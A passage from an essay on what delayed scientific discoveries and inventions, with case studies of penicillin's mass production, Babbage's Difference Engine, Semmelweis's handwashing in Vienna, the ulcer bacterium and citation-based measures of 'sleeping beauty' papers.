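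LIGO only had to detect gravitational waves, which had been passing through the earth all along. The Colorado apparatus had to create what physicists wanted to observe, because as far as anyone knows, no gas had ever condensed in this way before. Once one had, a laser and a camera were enough to photograph its shadow. Some equipment does both jobs. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, makes Higgs bosons and records the particles they decay into.

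A missing tool is easier to work around when scientists need it to observe something than when they need it to make something. Hulse and Taylor did not need a gravitational-wave detector because the orbit of a pulsar revealed the same effect. Physicists could not find a condensed gas in nature, so they had to make one. Tools for making things matter even more to inventors, who need one working example before production capacity becomes the problem.

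### Was the tool the last thing to arrive?

Krauss and Schindler both studied only successes, so their samples don't show how often a powerful new tool appeared and no major discovery followed. Without that number, it is hard to say how much the pace of discovery depends on tools.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, compared about 310,000 papers from 88 large facilities, such as particle accelerators and neutron sources, with roughly 3 million other papers by the same senior authors. The facility papers combined fields more widely and scored higher on novelty, measured by how unusual their combinations of journals were. The difference was largest outside the physical sciences. Comparing papers by the same scientists is sensible because facilities tend to give access to those who already have strong reputations. But scientists choose which projects to take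 to a facility, and the facility chooses among their proposals, so these projects may have been more novel from the start.

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) examined more than 3 million articles and found that the share whose main contribution was new methods doubled between 1980 and 2019. This is evidence that scientists put more of their effort into methods, but not that discovery sped up as a result.

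Even when a discovery clearly needed a tool, the tool may have been available for years. Krauss finds that 62 per cent of major discoveries used statistical methods, but the foundations of modern statistics date from the 1920s, so a discovery that used them in 1990 was probably held up by something else. X-ray diffraction, one of Dyson's own examples, dates from 1912, and William Astbury was using it to photograph DNA by 1938, fifteen years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure. Watson and Crick did need better photographs, above all Rosalind Franklin's, but few scientists had much reason to think the structure of DNA important until Avery, Chargaff, and Hershey and Chase had published their results.

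The first planet found around a sun-like star is a closer test, because the precision needed to detect it is known. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz discovered it in 1995 from the wobble it causes in its star, 51 Pegasi, which moves back and forth at nearly 60 metres a second. By the late 1980s a Canadian group could measure such movements to within about 13 metres a second, roughly as precisely as Mayor and Queloz. But the Canadians were following only about twenty stars, and planets of this kind are rare.

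Astronomers also had little reason to look for one. The planet is about as large as Jupiter but circles its star in just over four days, and they expected giant planets to take years, as Jupiter does. According to Schindler, many at first suspected that pulsations or spots on the star had caused the signal. A good enough instrument existed before 1995, but a larger search by people prepared to take a four-day orbit seriously came later.

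Sometimes a tool was missing because nobody had yet had the idea for it. Krauss finds that most of the ten most widely used tools cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. For X-ray diffraction, Max von Laue needed an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate, and physicists had had all three since Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. But for the next seventeen years they disagreed about whether X-rays were waves, and the experiment made sense only to someone who thought they might be.

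## The case that production capacity was missing

Once Max von Laue's experiment had worked, any physicist with an X-ray tube and a crystal could repeat it, but an inventor with one working specimen may still be years from a product.

### From a working specimen to a product

Yield, the share of the starting material that ends up as usable product, falls quickly in a long process. If each of ten steps keeps 80 per cent of the material, only about 11 per cent is left at the end. A chemist who needs a few milligrams for an experiment can accept this loss, but a manufacturer often can't. Manufacturers also need higher purity, because impurities that do no harm in a laboratory dish may poison a patient.

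Machines have a similar problem with tolerance, which is how far a part can be from its intended size and still work. A craftsman can file a few parts until they fit together, but doing the same for thousands may take years. Reliability also falls as the number of parts grows. The ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Even if each tube had lasted an average of 17,000 hours, or nearly two years, a tube would have failed about every hour. All these problems raise the cost of production, because the maker has to discard bad batches, purify the product again, or refit or replace parts.

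Jason Crawford argues at The Roots of Progress that nobody could have built a practical computer before the invention of the vacuum-tube amplifier in 1907. IBM's Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator, which used magnetic relays, was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. The vacuum-tube ENIAC multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the IBM machine. Crawford regards the IBM machine as an interesting demonstration rather than a practical computer, because he thinks a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

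Crawford also says the best evidence that an invention had to wait for a particular technology is that people had a strong economic or military motive to make it, several had already tried, and the new technology brought a large, measurable improvement in something that mattered. The case for the computer meets this standard, but many other claims that something "could not have been made" do not.

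### Complementary techniques

The missing technology often comes from another industry. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg writes that "the impact of invention A will often depend upon invention B", which may not exist yet. When Bell Labs researchers invented the laser, the company's patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent because light had never mattered to telephone communications. The laser was of little use to a telephone company without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was not good enough. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first optical one, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000.

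Aluminium also depended on a complementary technique. Hall and Héroult's process uses a great deal of electricity, which became much cheaper after the dynamo came into use in the early 1880s. Rosenberg gives aluminium as an example of an industry that cheap electricity created almost at once. The fall in price may help explain why two inventors on different continents found the process in the same year.

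Other uses of electricity took much longer. Rosenberg reports that electric power did not noticeably raise factory productivity until the 1920s, about forty years after the dynamo. In 1910 only a quarter of American factories used it. To get the full benefit, owners had to rearrange the whole factory, and many did not want to scrap a sound building designed for steam or water power. Manufacturers could produce electric motors by then, so production capacity was no longer the main obstacle. The owners were an unreceptive audience in the broad sense, but they had good financial reasons to wait.

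Production capacity also includes knowing how to manufacture something well. The American companies RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder but gave up before they had a usable product for the home. Matsushita and Sony then made thousands of small improvements in design and manufacturing. Rosenberg thinks the crucial difference was the Japanese companies' confidence, gained from manufacturing experience, that they could cut the cost far enough.

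Rosenberg calls this evidence anecdotal, and deliberately chose examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century. These examples show that a missing complement can delay an invention, but not how often this happens. Almost every invention depends on others, so a claim that an invention had to wait for a particular complement still has to meet Crawford's standard.

### Penicillin before 1941

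In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated a dish of staphylococci and that the bacteria near it were dissolving. He grew the mould in broth and named the active substance penicillin. He recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), that the fluid still stopped staphylococci from growing when he diluted it up to 1,000 times, and that it was no more toxic to white blood cells than broth without the mould. Every other antibacterial chemical he had tested harmed white blood cells more than it harmed bacteria.

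Fleming suggested in 1929 that penicillin could treat infections, but neither he nor his assistants could concentrate it without destroying it. "We were bacteriologists - not chemists", he explained. Penicillin was so unstable that he generally had none ready when a suitable patient turned up. A few years later Harold Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry, and two colleagues tried to purify it, but it lost its effect in the process, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*.

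Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on the problem in 1939. The biochemist Norman Heatley extracted penicillin from the culture fluid into a solvent, amyl acetate, and then back into clean water, leaving many impurities behind. Edward Abraham removed more of them by passing the solution through a column of alumina, which holds back some substances more than others. In 1940 the group infected eight mice with a deadly dose of streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*).

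A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so treating people required far more penicillin. The History of Science Museum's *Original penicillin culture and specimen* puts the amount needed to treat one case of blood poisoning at 2,000 litres of culture fluid. The laboratory was processing up to 500 litres a week, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, so one patient would have used at least four weeks' output. The group grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and employed a team of women to look after it.

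The group's first patient was Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with a severe infection that had begun with a scratch. He received penicillin on 12 February 1941, and within a day his temperature fell and the infection began to heal. His doctors recovered penicillin from his urine and gave it to him again, but they could not make enough, and after five days they had none left. He relapsed and died on 15 March, according to the University of Oxford's *Penicillium notatum*.

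### Penicillin in America

British chemical companies were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States. In July 1941 they reached a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation. Within weeks Andrew Moyer, a scientist there, had raised the yield by feeding the mould lactose instead of sucrose. He then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and got ten times as much penicillin. The laboratory had been looking for uses for this liquor and tried it in nearly all its fermentation work.

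The Oxford group had grown the mould on the surface of the liquid, where it could get air, so doubling the output required about twice as many vessels. A mould that grew throughout a deep tank would use the space much better, but the Oxford mould produced only traces of penicillin when submerged. The Peoria laboratory tested other strains and found one that gave acceptable yields. After a worldwide search, the most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. Gaynes reports that it made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Scientists elsewhere then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create mutants that produced even more.

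If the gains from corn-steep liquor and the cantaloupe strain multiplied together, the fluid needed for one patient would have fallen from 2,000 litres to about 33. Engineers still had to grow the mould in large tanks, where they had to blow sterile air through the liquid, stir it and keep it cool. Corn-steep liquor foamed badly when they did this, until the drug company Squibb found an additive that prevented it. Producers could also lose up to two-thirds of the penicillin during purification.

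Pfizer, a chemical company in Brooklyn, already knew how to grow mould on an industrial scale. It had used mould to make citric acid since 1919, and had later used deep tanks to make gluconic acid, according to the American Chemical Society's *Pfizer's work on penicillin for World War II* (2008). But the executive John Smith hesitated. He pointed out that a company loses far more when a 2,000-gallon tank goes bad than when a flask does. He also feared that someone else would find a cheaper method after Pfizer had invested millions, as The Chemical Engineer recounts. His colleague Jasper Kane insisted there was no other way at the time.

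Pfizer converted an old ice plant, which already had the necessary refrigeration, and installed fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks that together held about 400,000 litres. The factory opened on 1 March 1944 and was soon producing more penicillin in a month than the company had made in all of 1943.

American penicillin output rose nearly eightyfold in a year, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. By 1949 it was 133,229 billion, and the price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents.

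### What each step supplied

| Step | What it supplied | Obstacle it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming's experiments, 1928–29 | Knowledge that penicillin stops common bacteria and spares white blood cells | Missing evidence |
| Extraction and purification at Oxford, from 1939 | A way to concentrate penicillin without destroying it | Missing tools |
| Mice in 1940, patients in 1941 | Good reason to believe that it cures infections inside the body | Missing evidence |
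| Corn-steep liquor, 1941 | Ten times the yield | Missing production capacity |
| New strains of mould, from 1941 | A higher yield, and growth in deep tanks | Missing production capacity |
| Deep-tank factories, 1944 | Enough penicillin for armies, and soon for civilians | Missing production capacity |

Improving production also required discoveries, since nobody had known that corn-steep liquor or a mould from a cantaloupe would help. But by mid-1941 researchers knew much more about whether penicillin worked than about how to make it in quantity. Treating more patients in Oxford could have strengthened the evidence that it worked, but supplying an army required a better process.

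The shortage also made it hard to collect evidence. Drug companies hesitated to invest because only a few patients had received penicillin, and doctors could not treat many more until the companies produced it. George Merck, head of Merck & Co., doubted that existing methods could ever make enough. At a meeting in New York in December 1941, Robert Coghill of the Peoria laboratory reported the success with corn-steep liquor. Merck immediately said that if his laboratories could confirm it, industry could produce the kilogram that Florey wanted for trials.

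A lack of production capacity is a weaker explanation for the years before 1939. A mouse needs very little penicillin, so researchers could have tested it on infected mice long before anyone could build a factory. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* notes that Fleming injected his mould broth into a healthy rabbit and found it harmless, but did not then try it on an infected animal. Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, treated patients with crude penicillin about a decade before the Oxford group did. Wainwright and Swan describe his case notes in *C.G. Paine and the earliest surviving clinical records of penicillin therapy*.

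In his Nobel lecture, also called *Penicillin* (1945), Florey blamed the slow progress on poor chemistry and a lack of cooperation between chemists and biologists. He remembered the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi saying in 1929 that existing methods could extract any natural substance if there was a quick test for it. Fleming's culture plates provided such a test. But Szent-Györgyi's remark was about biochemistry in general, and Raistrick's failure shows that penicillin was a difficult case.

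Fleming recalled that few people paid attention to penicillin until the sulphonamides, synthetic drugs introduced in the 1930s, changed doctors' minds about treating bacterial infections with chemicals. Inadequate methods, missing evidence and an unreceptive audience therefore held penicillin back in its first decade. Production capacity was the main obstacle for only about three of the sixteen years between Fleming's observation and mass production.

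A Dutch company's experience partly tests what manufacturers could have done earlier. In 1943, under German occupation, a yeast and spirits factory in Delft began working on penicillin with only Fleming's 1929 paper as a guide. Its scientists tested 18 strains from a Dutch fungus collection and grew the best one in milk bottles. They later obtained a Swiss journal article describing the Allies' methods and used those methods to isolate the drug. They produced it from July 1944 and put it on sale in January 1946. Another fermentation company might have started in the 1930s, but it would have had less reason to try than the Delft factory did. By 1942 even the German authorities were asking the Dutch collection for the mould.

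### Babbage's Difference Engine

Researchers could measure how much penicillin each new method produced. It is harder to say whether the English mathematician Charles Babbage could have built his calculating machines, because he never finished one.

Babbage wanted to get rid of errors in the printed tables that navigators, astronomers and bankers used. One writer reported in 1834 that 40 volumes of tables, chosen at random, had 3,700 acknowledged errors. Babbage's Difference Engine was designed to calculate each number by addition alone and prepare the printing plates itself.

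The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 show how this works. The differences between them are 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and this third difference is 6 for all consecutive cubes. To find the next cube, the engine adds 6 to 18 to get 24, adds 24 to 37 to get 61, and adds 61 to 64 to get 125. The same method works for any polynomial (a sum of whole-number powers of *x* with fixed multipliers) because repeated differences eventually become constant. Polynomials can approximate many other functions, such as logarithms.

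Difference Engine No. 1 needed about 25,000 parts. Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, made about 12,000 of them before the two fell out in 1833 over payment for moving the workshop. By the time the British government paid Clement's last bill in 1834, it had spent £17,470 on the project, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives at the price of the *John Bull*, built in 1831. The government formally withdrew in 1842, partly because George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called the engine "worthless".

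Historians have often blamed the failure on Victorian engineering. In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, the curator Doron Swade found no evidence from Babbage's time for that view. In 1985 Swade and colleagues at the Science Museum in London set out to test it by building Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849. The machine worked to 31 figures and had only a third as many parts as his first Difference Engine.

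Measurements of Clement's surviving parts showed that he could make copies that matched to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. The museum used modern machinery, but only to a precision it was confident Victorian craftsmen could have achieved. Its engineers also had to correct Babbage's drawings. The mechanism for carrying a digit, for example, would not have worked as drawn because some parts were the wrong way round. The finished engine kept jamming for months before it completed its first full-scale calculation on 29 November 1991. The museum added the printer in 2002.

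Victorian precision was therefore good enough. But the museum used computer-controlled machines for much of the machining, so its success does not show that a Victorian workshop could have made thousands of parts to that standard at an affordable cost. Even with those machines, repeated parts were not interchangeable, and the engineers had to adjust them by a few thousandths of an inch. Clement's work is better evidence that the job was feasible. In 1832 he assembled a section of the first engine from about 2,000 parts, and it still works.

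A cruder engine was also possible. In 1843 Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son inspired by an account of Babbage's work, completed one with a wooden frame, using hand tools and a primitive lathe, and it worked when they showed it to the Swedish Royal Academy. But it was smaller and simpler than Babbage's machines, and Swade's experience of building No. 2 suggested that Babbage did need high precision.

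The need for precision probably hurt the project mainly by raising its cost. Clement's parts cost nearly £1.50 each, and at that rate the remaining 13,000 would have cost another £19,000, though this estimate is crude because much of the early money must have gone on designs and tools. The project was also poorly managed. The Science Museum insisted on a fixed-price contract for its own engine to avoid the open-ended spending that Babbage had run into. Demand was doubtful too, if the country's leading official astronomer saw no use for the machine. When Babbage offered the government his much simpler second design in 1852, it gave him no encouragement.

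The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that politics, economics and personalities affected the outcome as much as technology did. This seems right for the Difference Engine, and may even overstate the role of technology.

### The Analytical Engine

Babbage's other machine, the Analytical Engine, was designed to follow any sequence of operations on punched cards, whereas a difference engine performs one fixed kind of calculation. Its results could also determine which operations came next. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" for working on them, much like the memory and processor of a modern computer. Babbage refined the design from 1834 until he died in 1871, but he never seriously tried to build a full-scale version and left only a small, unfinished piece of the mill.

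Crawford wrote that Babbage had only an unfinished design that "could never have been built with the technology of the day". He was discussing who invented the computer, and his description fits the Analytical Engine, not Difference Engine No. 2. The museum built Difference Engine No. 2, so its success does not refute Crawford's claim. That success supports Swade's broader conclusion, that Babbage's designs were well within the realm of possibility, only for the machine the museum built.

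The Analytical Engine would have used similar wheels and levers, so the need for precision alone probably would not have ruled it out. But it would have been much more complicated, and the museum already had trouble with the 4,000 parts of the calculating section it built. Nobody made a determined attempt to build the Analytical Engine, so by Crawford's own standard of evidence, the claim that nobody could have built it is only a judgement. Crawford has a stronger case that it would not have been a practical computer. IBM's relay-based machine came more than a century after Babbage began his design and, by Crawford's estimate, was still barely faster than a person with a calculator.

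### Impossible, too expensive or not paid for

"It could not be made" can mean that no known method would work, that the only method costs more than the product is worth, or that people could have paid for it and chose not to. In early 1941 nobody could have produced useful amounts of penicillin in deep tanks with the Oxford mould at any price. More trays and staff would have increased output from surface culture, but at great expense. Aluminium was also too expensive for most purposes before 1886. A government that wanted the Difference Engine badly enough could probably have afforded it.

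These are easy to confuse. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines for aircraft impractical, and within a year the British were running one. The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever engineers can build is worth making. Rosenberg's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which flew very well but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

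Whether something is too expensive also depends on who is paying. Fleming observed that the Oxford results appeared during a great war, when "production can go on regardless of cost". The US government examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 to make penicillin, and gave them priority for building materials. Money and priority helped a great deal but did not remove the delay. Pfizer's factory opened nearly two and a half years after officials first brought the drug companies together in October 1941.

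## The case that the audience was unreceptive

In 1944 doctors wanted more penicillin than factories could make. Nearly a century earlier, Ignaz Semmelweis, a young doctor in Vienna, faced an unreceptive audience instead. He showed that washing hands in a cheap solution of chlorinated lime prevented deaths in childbirth, but most professors of obstetrics rejected his explanation.

### Barber's sources of resistance

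By 1961, historians had written a good deal about churches and governments that opposed science. That year, Bernard Barber published a paper on resistance by scientists themselves, and complained in its subtitle that this resistance had not received the same scrutiny (quoted in Lederberg 2004). He divided the sources of this resistance into cultural ones, meaning the beliefs scientists bring to their work, and social ones, meaning their relations with one another.

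The main cultural source of resistance to a new idea is the theory that scientists already hold. Mendel's contemporaries thought of inheritance as a single whole, so the idea that traits are passed on separately made little sense to them. Beliefs about method also cause resistance. Lord Kelvin had trouble accepting James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he could not make a mechanical model of it.

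Among the social sources of resistance, Barber emphasised professional standing. Mendel, a monk in a provincial town, sent his results to the eminent botanist Carl Nägeli, who did not take them seriously. In 1886 Lord Rayleigh, the father of the physicist whose 1947 experiments Polanyi described, submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name was somehow missing from it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Specialisation is another source, because experts tend to discount outsiders. Many doctors resisted Louis Pasteur's germ theory partly because he was a chemist.

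Barber did not claim that scientists resist most discoveries, or that they are no more open-minded than other people. The cultural sources of resistance he described also overlap with missing evidence, because a clash with a well-supported theory is a reason for doubt. Polanyi thought scientists were right to act on it. The Rayleigh case is much clearer, because the committee judged the same paper twice and only the name had changed.

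### Semmelweis in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that women catch during or soon after giving birth. The Vienna General Hospital had two free maternity clinics. From about 1840, doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second. The hospital assigned women mainly by the day they arrived, so the patients in the two clinics should have been similar. However, some healthier women probably managed to avoid the First Clinic because of its bad reputation, which Semmelweis's figures support.

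| Year | First Clinic (doctors), deaths per 100 births | Second Clinic (midwives), deaths per 100 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 1842 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| 1843 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 1844 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 1845 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 1847 (First Clinic washes hands from mid-May) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1849 (Semmelweis leaves in March) | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1850 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

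Semmelweis became first assistant in the First Clinic in July 1846 and tested several explanations for the difference. He asked the priest who gave dying women the last rites not to ring his bell, in case it was frightening the patients, but this had no effect. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed much the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors, who unlike the midwives attended autopsies, were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the corpses to women in labour.

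Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated his results from the original tables. The First Clinic's death rate was 18.3 per cent in April 1847, the last full month before handwashing, and averaged 2.0 per cent from June 1847 to February 1849.

The death rate had also fallen once before the handwashing began, to 4.9 per cent between November 1846 and March 1847. Semmelweis had a good explanation, which was that another doctor, Breit, had held his post during those months and, like his students, rarely went to autopsies. Semmelweis returned on 20 March and spent his mornings dissecting corpses before he examined patients. In April, 57 of the 312 women admitted died. Older records also fitted his explanation. Before the hospital introduced pathological anatomy in 1823, typically fewer than 1 per cent of women died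 in a year. In 1823, 7.5 per cent died.

### His own ward and everyone else's

Semmelweis could try his theory before anyone accepted it, once he had permission to make the staff wash their hands. But the order worked only if they followed it. In September 1847 the death rate rose to 4.6 per cent, which he blamed on careless washing by students and junior doctors. He enforced the rule more strictly the following winter, and in March and August 1848 no women in the First Clinic died.

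Semmelweis's authority was temporary and limited to his clinic. Johann Klein, the professor in charge, thought the improvement was natural variation. In 1848 Josef Skoda, a professor who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to examine the results. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began work, according to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025). Klein did not extend Semmelweis's appointment when it ended in March 1849. Semmelweis then tried to produce the disease in rabbits. Seven of the nine in his first experiment had injuries like those of the women, but the results of a second were ambiguous. The professor who ran the second experiment told him that only more clinical trials could settle the question, but Semmelweis no longer had a clinic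 in which to run them.

Semmelweis's successor, Carl Braun, openly opposed the theory. Lynøe and colleagues write that the doctors' clinic, the First Clinic, then washed only half-heartedly, and that deaths there peaked at 9.1 per cent in 1854. But deaths in the midwives' clinic also rose that year, to 6.2 per cent, so careless doctors cannot have been the whole cause. From 1849 to 1858, 3.6 per cent of patients died in the doctors' clinic and 3.4 per cent in the midwives' clinic, compared with 9.9 and 3.9 per cent from 1841 to 1846. The small gap between the clinics under Braun suggests that much of the washing continued, though the figures can't show how carefully anyone did it.

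Many doctors in other countries adopted chlorine washing without accepting Semmelweis's theory, and doctors in Britain, where the idea of contagion was more popular, were already washing with chlorine. The theory took longer to gain acceptance. Joseph Späth, a Viennese obstetrician whom Semmelweis counted among his main opponents, had changed his mind by 1864. He remarked that virtually all obstetricians now thought Semmelweis was right but that few admitted it.

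### Did his critics have good reasons?

Defenders of Semmelweis's critics usually argue that he could not explain how the particles caused disease and that he published late. Geologists made a similar complaint about continental drift, which lacked a plausible mechanism. Stang and colleagues point out that accepting Semmelweis's theory meant giving up the two prevailing explanations (bad air, and the influence of weather, sky and earth) about thirty years before anyone could offer germs as an alternative. He did not publish his full account until 1861, and it was long, repetitive and insulting to his opponents.

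The first results to reach other cities were also the weakest. In late 1847 Semmelweis's friend Ferdinand von Hebra published figures from the first seven months of handwashing, when 3.0 per cent of the women had died. The death rate would have been lower, but in October doctors had examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb and then examined others without washing. Semmelweis realised that matter from living patients was dangerous too, and extended the rule to every examination.

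In his article, Hebra invited the heads of other maternity clinics to check the results, and most of the replies were negative. Carl Levy in Copenhagen objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill anyone, and that the improvement might be chance. His second objection was reasonable at the time. From March to September 1841, also seven months, the First Clinic had recorded a death rate of 3.2 per cent with no handwashing. Levy had no way of knowing what Semmelweis later explained, that such figures were too low because the clinic had moved sick women to other wards, where nobody counted them as maternity patients. In May 1841 the clinic had recorded only two deaths, but by Semmelweis's estimate it had moved 60 to 80 sick women.

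Lynøe and colleagues think a counting error made things worse. One of Semmelweis's tables gives 912 births for February 1847 when the true number was almost certainly 312, which lowers the death rate for the five months up to May from 7.8 to 5.6 per cent. But that table appeared in his 1861 book, so the error may not have misled anyone in 1847.

A death rate of 1.3 per cent over a whole year, level with the midwives' rate, was much harder to explain by chance. Readers abroad learned only part of this. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an unsigned journal notice from January 1852, called his testimony "overwhelming" but said he had proved that the disease passed from patient to patient. Its readers would not have learned that the danger came mainly from corpses.

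Klein had no such excuse, since the deaths were in his own clinic. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Klein and his fellow doctors had a strong motive for doubt, because accepting the results meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women and babies. They contrast this with the reception of Joseph Lister, who reported in 1870 that antiseptic surgery had reduced deaths. Lister had data on only 75 patients, but he aimed his method at germs in the air and did not blame surgeons' hands. The comparison is imperfect, because Lister could cite Pasteur and many surgeons in London and America resisted him for years.

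By the end of 1848 Semmelweis had much better evidence for handwashing than for his theory of the disease. Although the professors had fair reasons to doubt the theory, they had few to refuse a trial of handwashing, which any clinic could afford for a few months.

### The ulcer bacterium

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's inflamed stomach. Doctors had seen such bacteria since the 1890s, and some had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine), but most had dropped the idea by the mid-twentieth century. The usual explanation is that a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) argues that researchers had abandoned the hypothesis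 before Palmer's study appeared.

By the early 1980s, specialists thought that excess acid caused ulcers and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. They also had drugs that reduced acid and healed ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back. Barry Marshall, a trainee, began working with Warren in 1981, and in 1982 they examined 100 patients. All 13 patients with an ulcer of the upper intestine had the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

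Marshall submitted the results to the 1983 meeting of the Australian Gastroenterological Society. The organisers accepted 59 of 67 submissions and rejected his, as Thagard (1997) recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. Warren and Marshall first reported the bacterium in letters to *The Lancet* in 1983. The journal published their full study in 1984 despite negative reviews from its referees.

Microbiologists were much more interested. Several who heard Marshall speak in Brussels in 1983 soon found the bacterium in their own patients. Barber would have expected them, as specialists, to discount a trainee, but they had no theory of ulcers to defend.

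The evidence that the bacterium caused ulcers was still weak. Finding the two together did not show which came first, or whether something else caused both. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and ten days later his stomach was infected and inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager" and says even interested specialists disliked hearing the claim pushed so hard. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall had come across as a zealot and had called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

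The first substantial trial ran from 1985 to 1987, with 100 patients who had both the bacterium and an ulcer of the upper intestine. Each received either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, which kills bacteria, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of patients whose infection cleared and 61 per cent of those whose infection persisted. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second.

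This was strong evidence when Marshall and his colleagues published it in 1988, but it was not conclusive. They had assigned patients to drugs at random, but the most striking comparison was between patients who had lost the infection and those who had not, and these groups might have differed in other ways. Peterson objected in 1991 that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. Bismuth also turns stools dark, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. In 1993 an Austrian group avoided both problems by leaving bismuth out. Ulcers came back in about 85 per cent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, and in very few of those who also took antibiotics.

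In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that ulcer patients with the infection should receive antibiotics. The trade publication BioWorld remarked at the time that the supporting data had long been available. Some of it had, but the trial that dealt with the bismuth objection was only about a year old.

For the years before 1988, the record supports Hook's defence of the early sceptics. Many of them also tested the claim, which Polanyi's physicists had declined to do. A researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in Britain thought the idea that the bacterium caused stomach diseases, including cancer, was "totally crazy" but worth disproving. He eventually concluded that it was a major cause of both ulcers and stomach cancer.

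The story of rejection fits funders and practising doctors better. Government funding agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the work, and drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of antibiotics that anyone could sell, so researchers often used money meant for other projects. An earlier grant might have produced the evidence sooner. Practising doctors were slow even when they had both the evidence and the drugs. According to Thagard, many were still treating ulcers with antacids alone in 1996, and some learned of the new treatment from their patients.

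### Measuring delayed recognition

Semmelweis and Marshall are famous partly because their stories are dramatic. Citation records allow a less selective search for ideas that were slow to gain attention. In 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that is hardly cited for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. The number of sleeping beauties that he and others found depended on the cut-offs they chose for the length of the sleep and the number of citations that followed.

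Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure without cut-offs, the "beauty coefficient" $B$. Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives at age $t$ in years, and let $t_m$ be its age in the year it receives the most. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, $c_0$, to its citations in the best year, $c_{t_m}$. The height of that line at age $t$ is

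$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t$$

and the coefficient is

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

For each year up to the one with the most citations, this measure divides the gap between the line and the actual citations by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. Each nonzero gap is divided by 1, and $B$ is their sum, 15. If the paper had received two citations in each of the three middle years, the gaps in those years would have been 0.5, 3 and 5.5. Each would be divided by 2, giving a $B$ of 4.5. A paper whose citations rise steadily, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores 0. A paper "awakens" in the year when its citations are furthest below the line. In the first example, that is the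 year before the ten citations arrive.

Ke and colleagues calculated $B$ for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, and separately for about 385,000 physics papers. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, since most papers scored low and the number of papers fell gradually as scores rose, with a few extreme cases. Chance does not explain the high scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations in the physics collection, keeping their chronological order, the highest score was 30. In the real data, one physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

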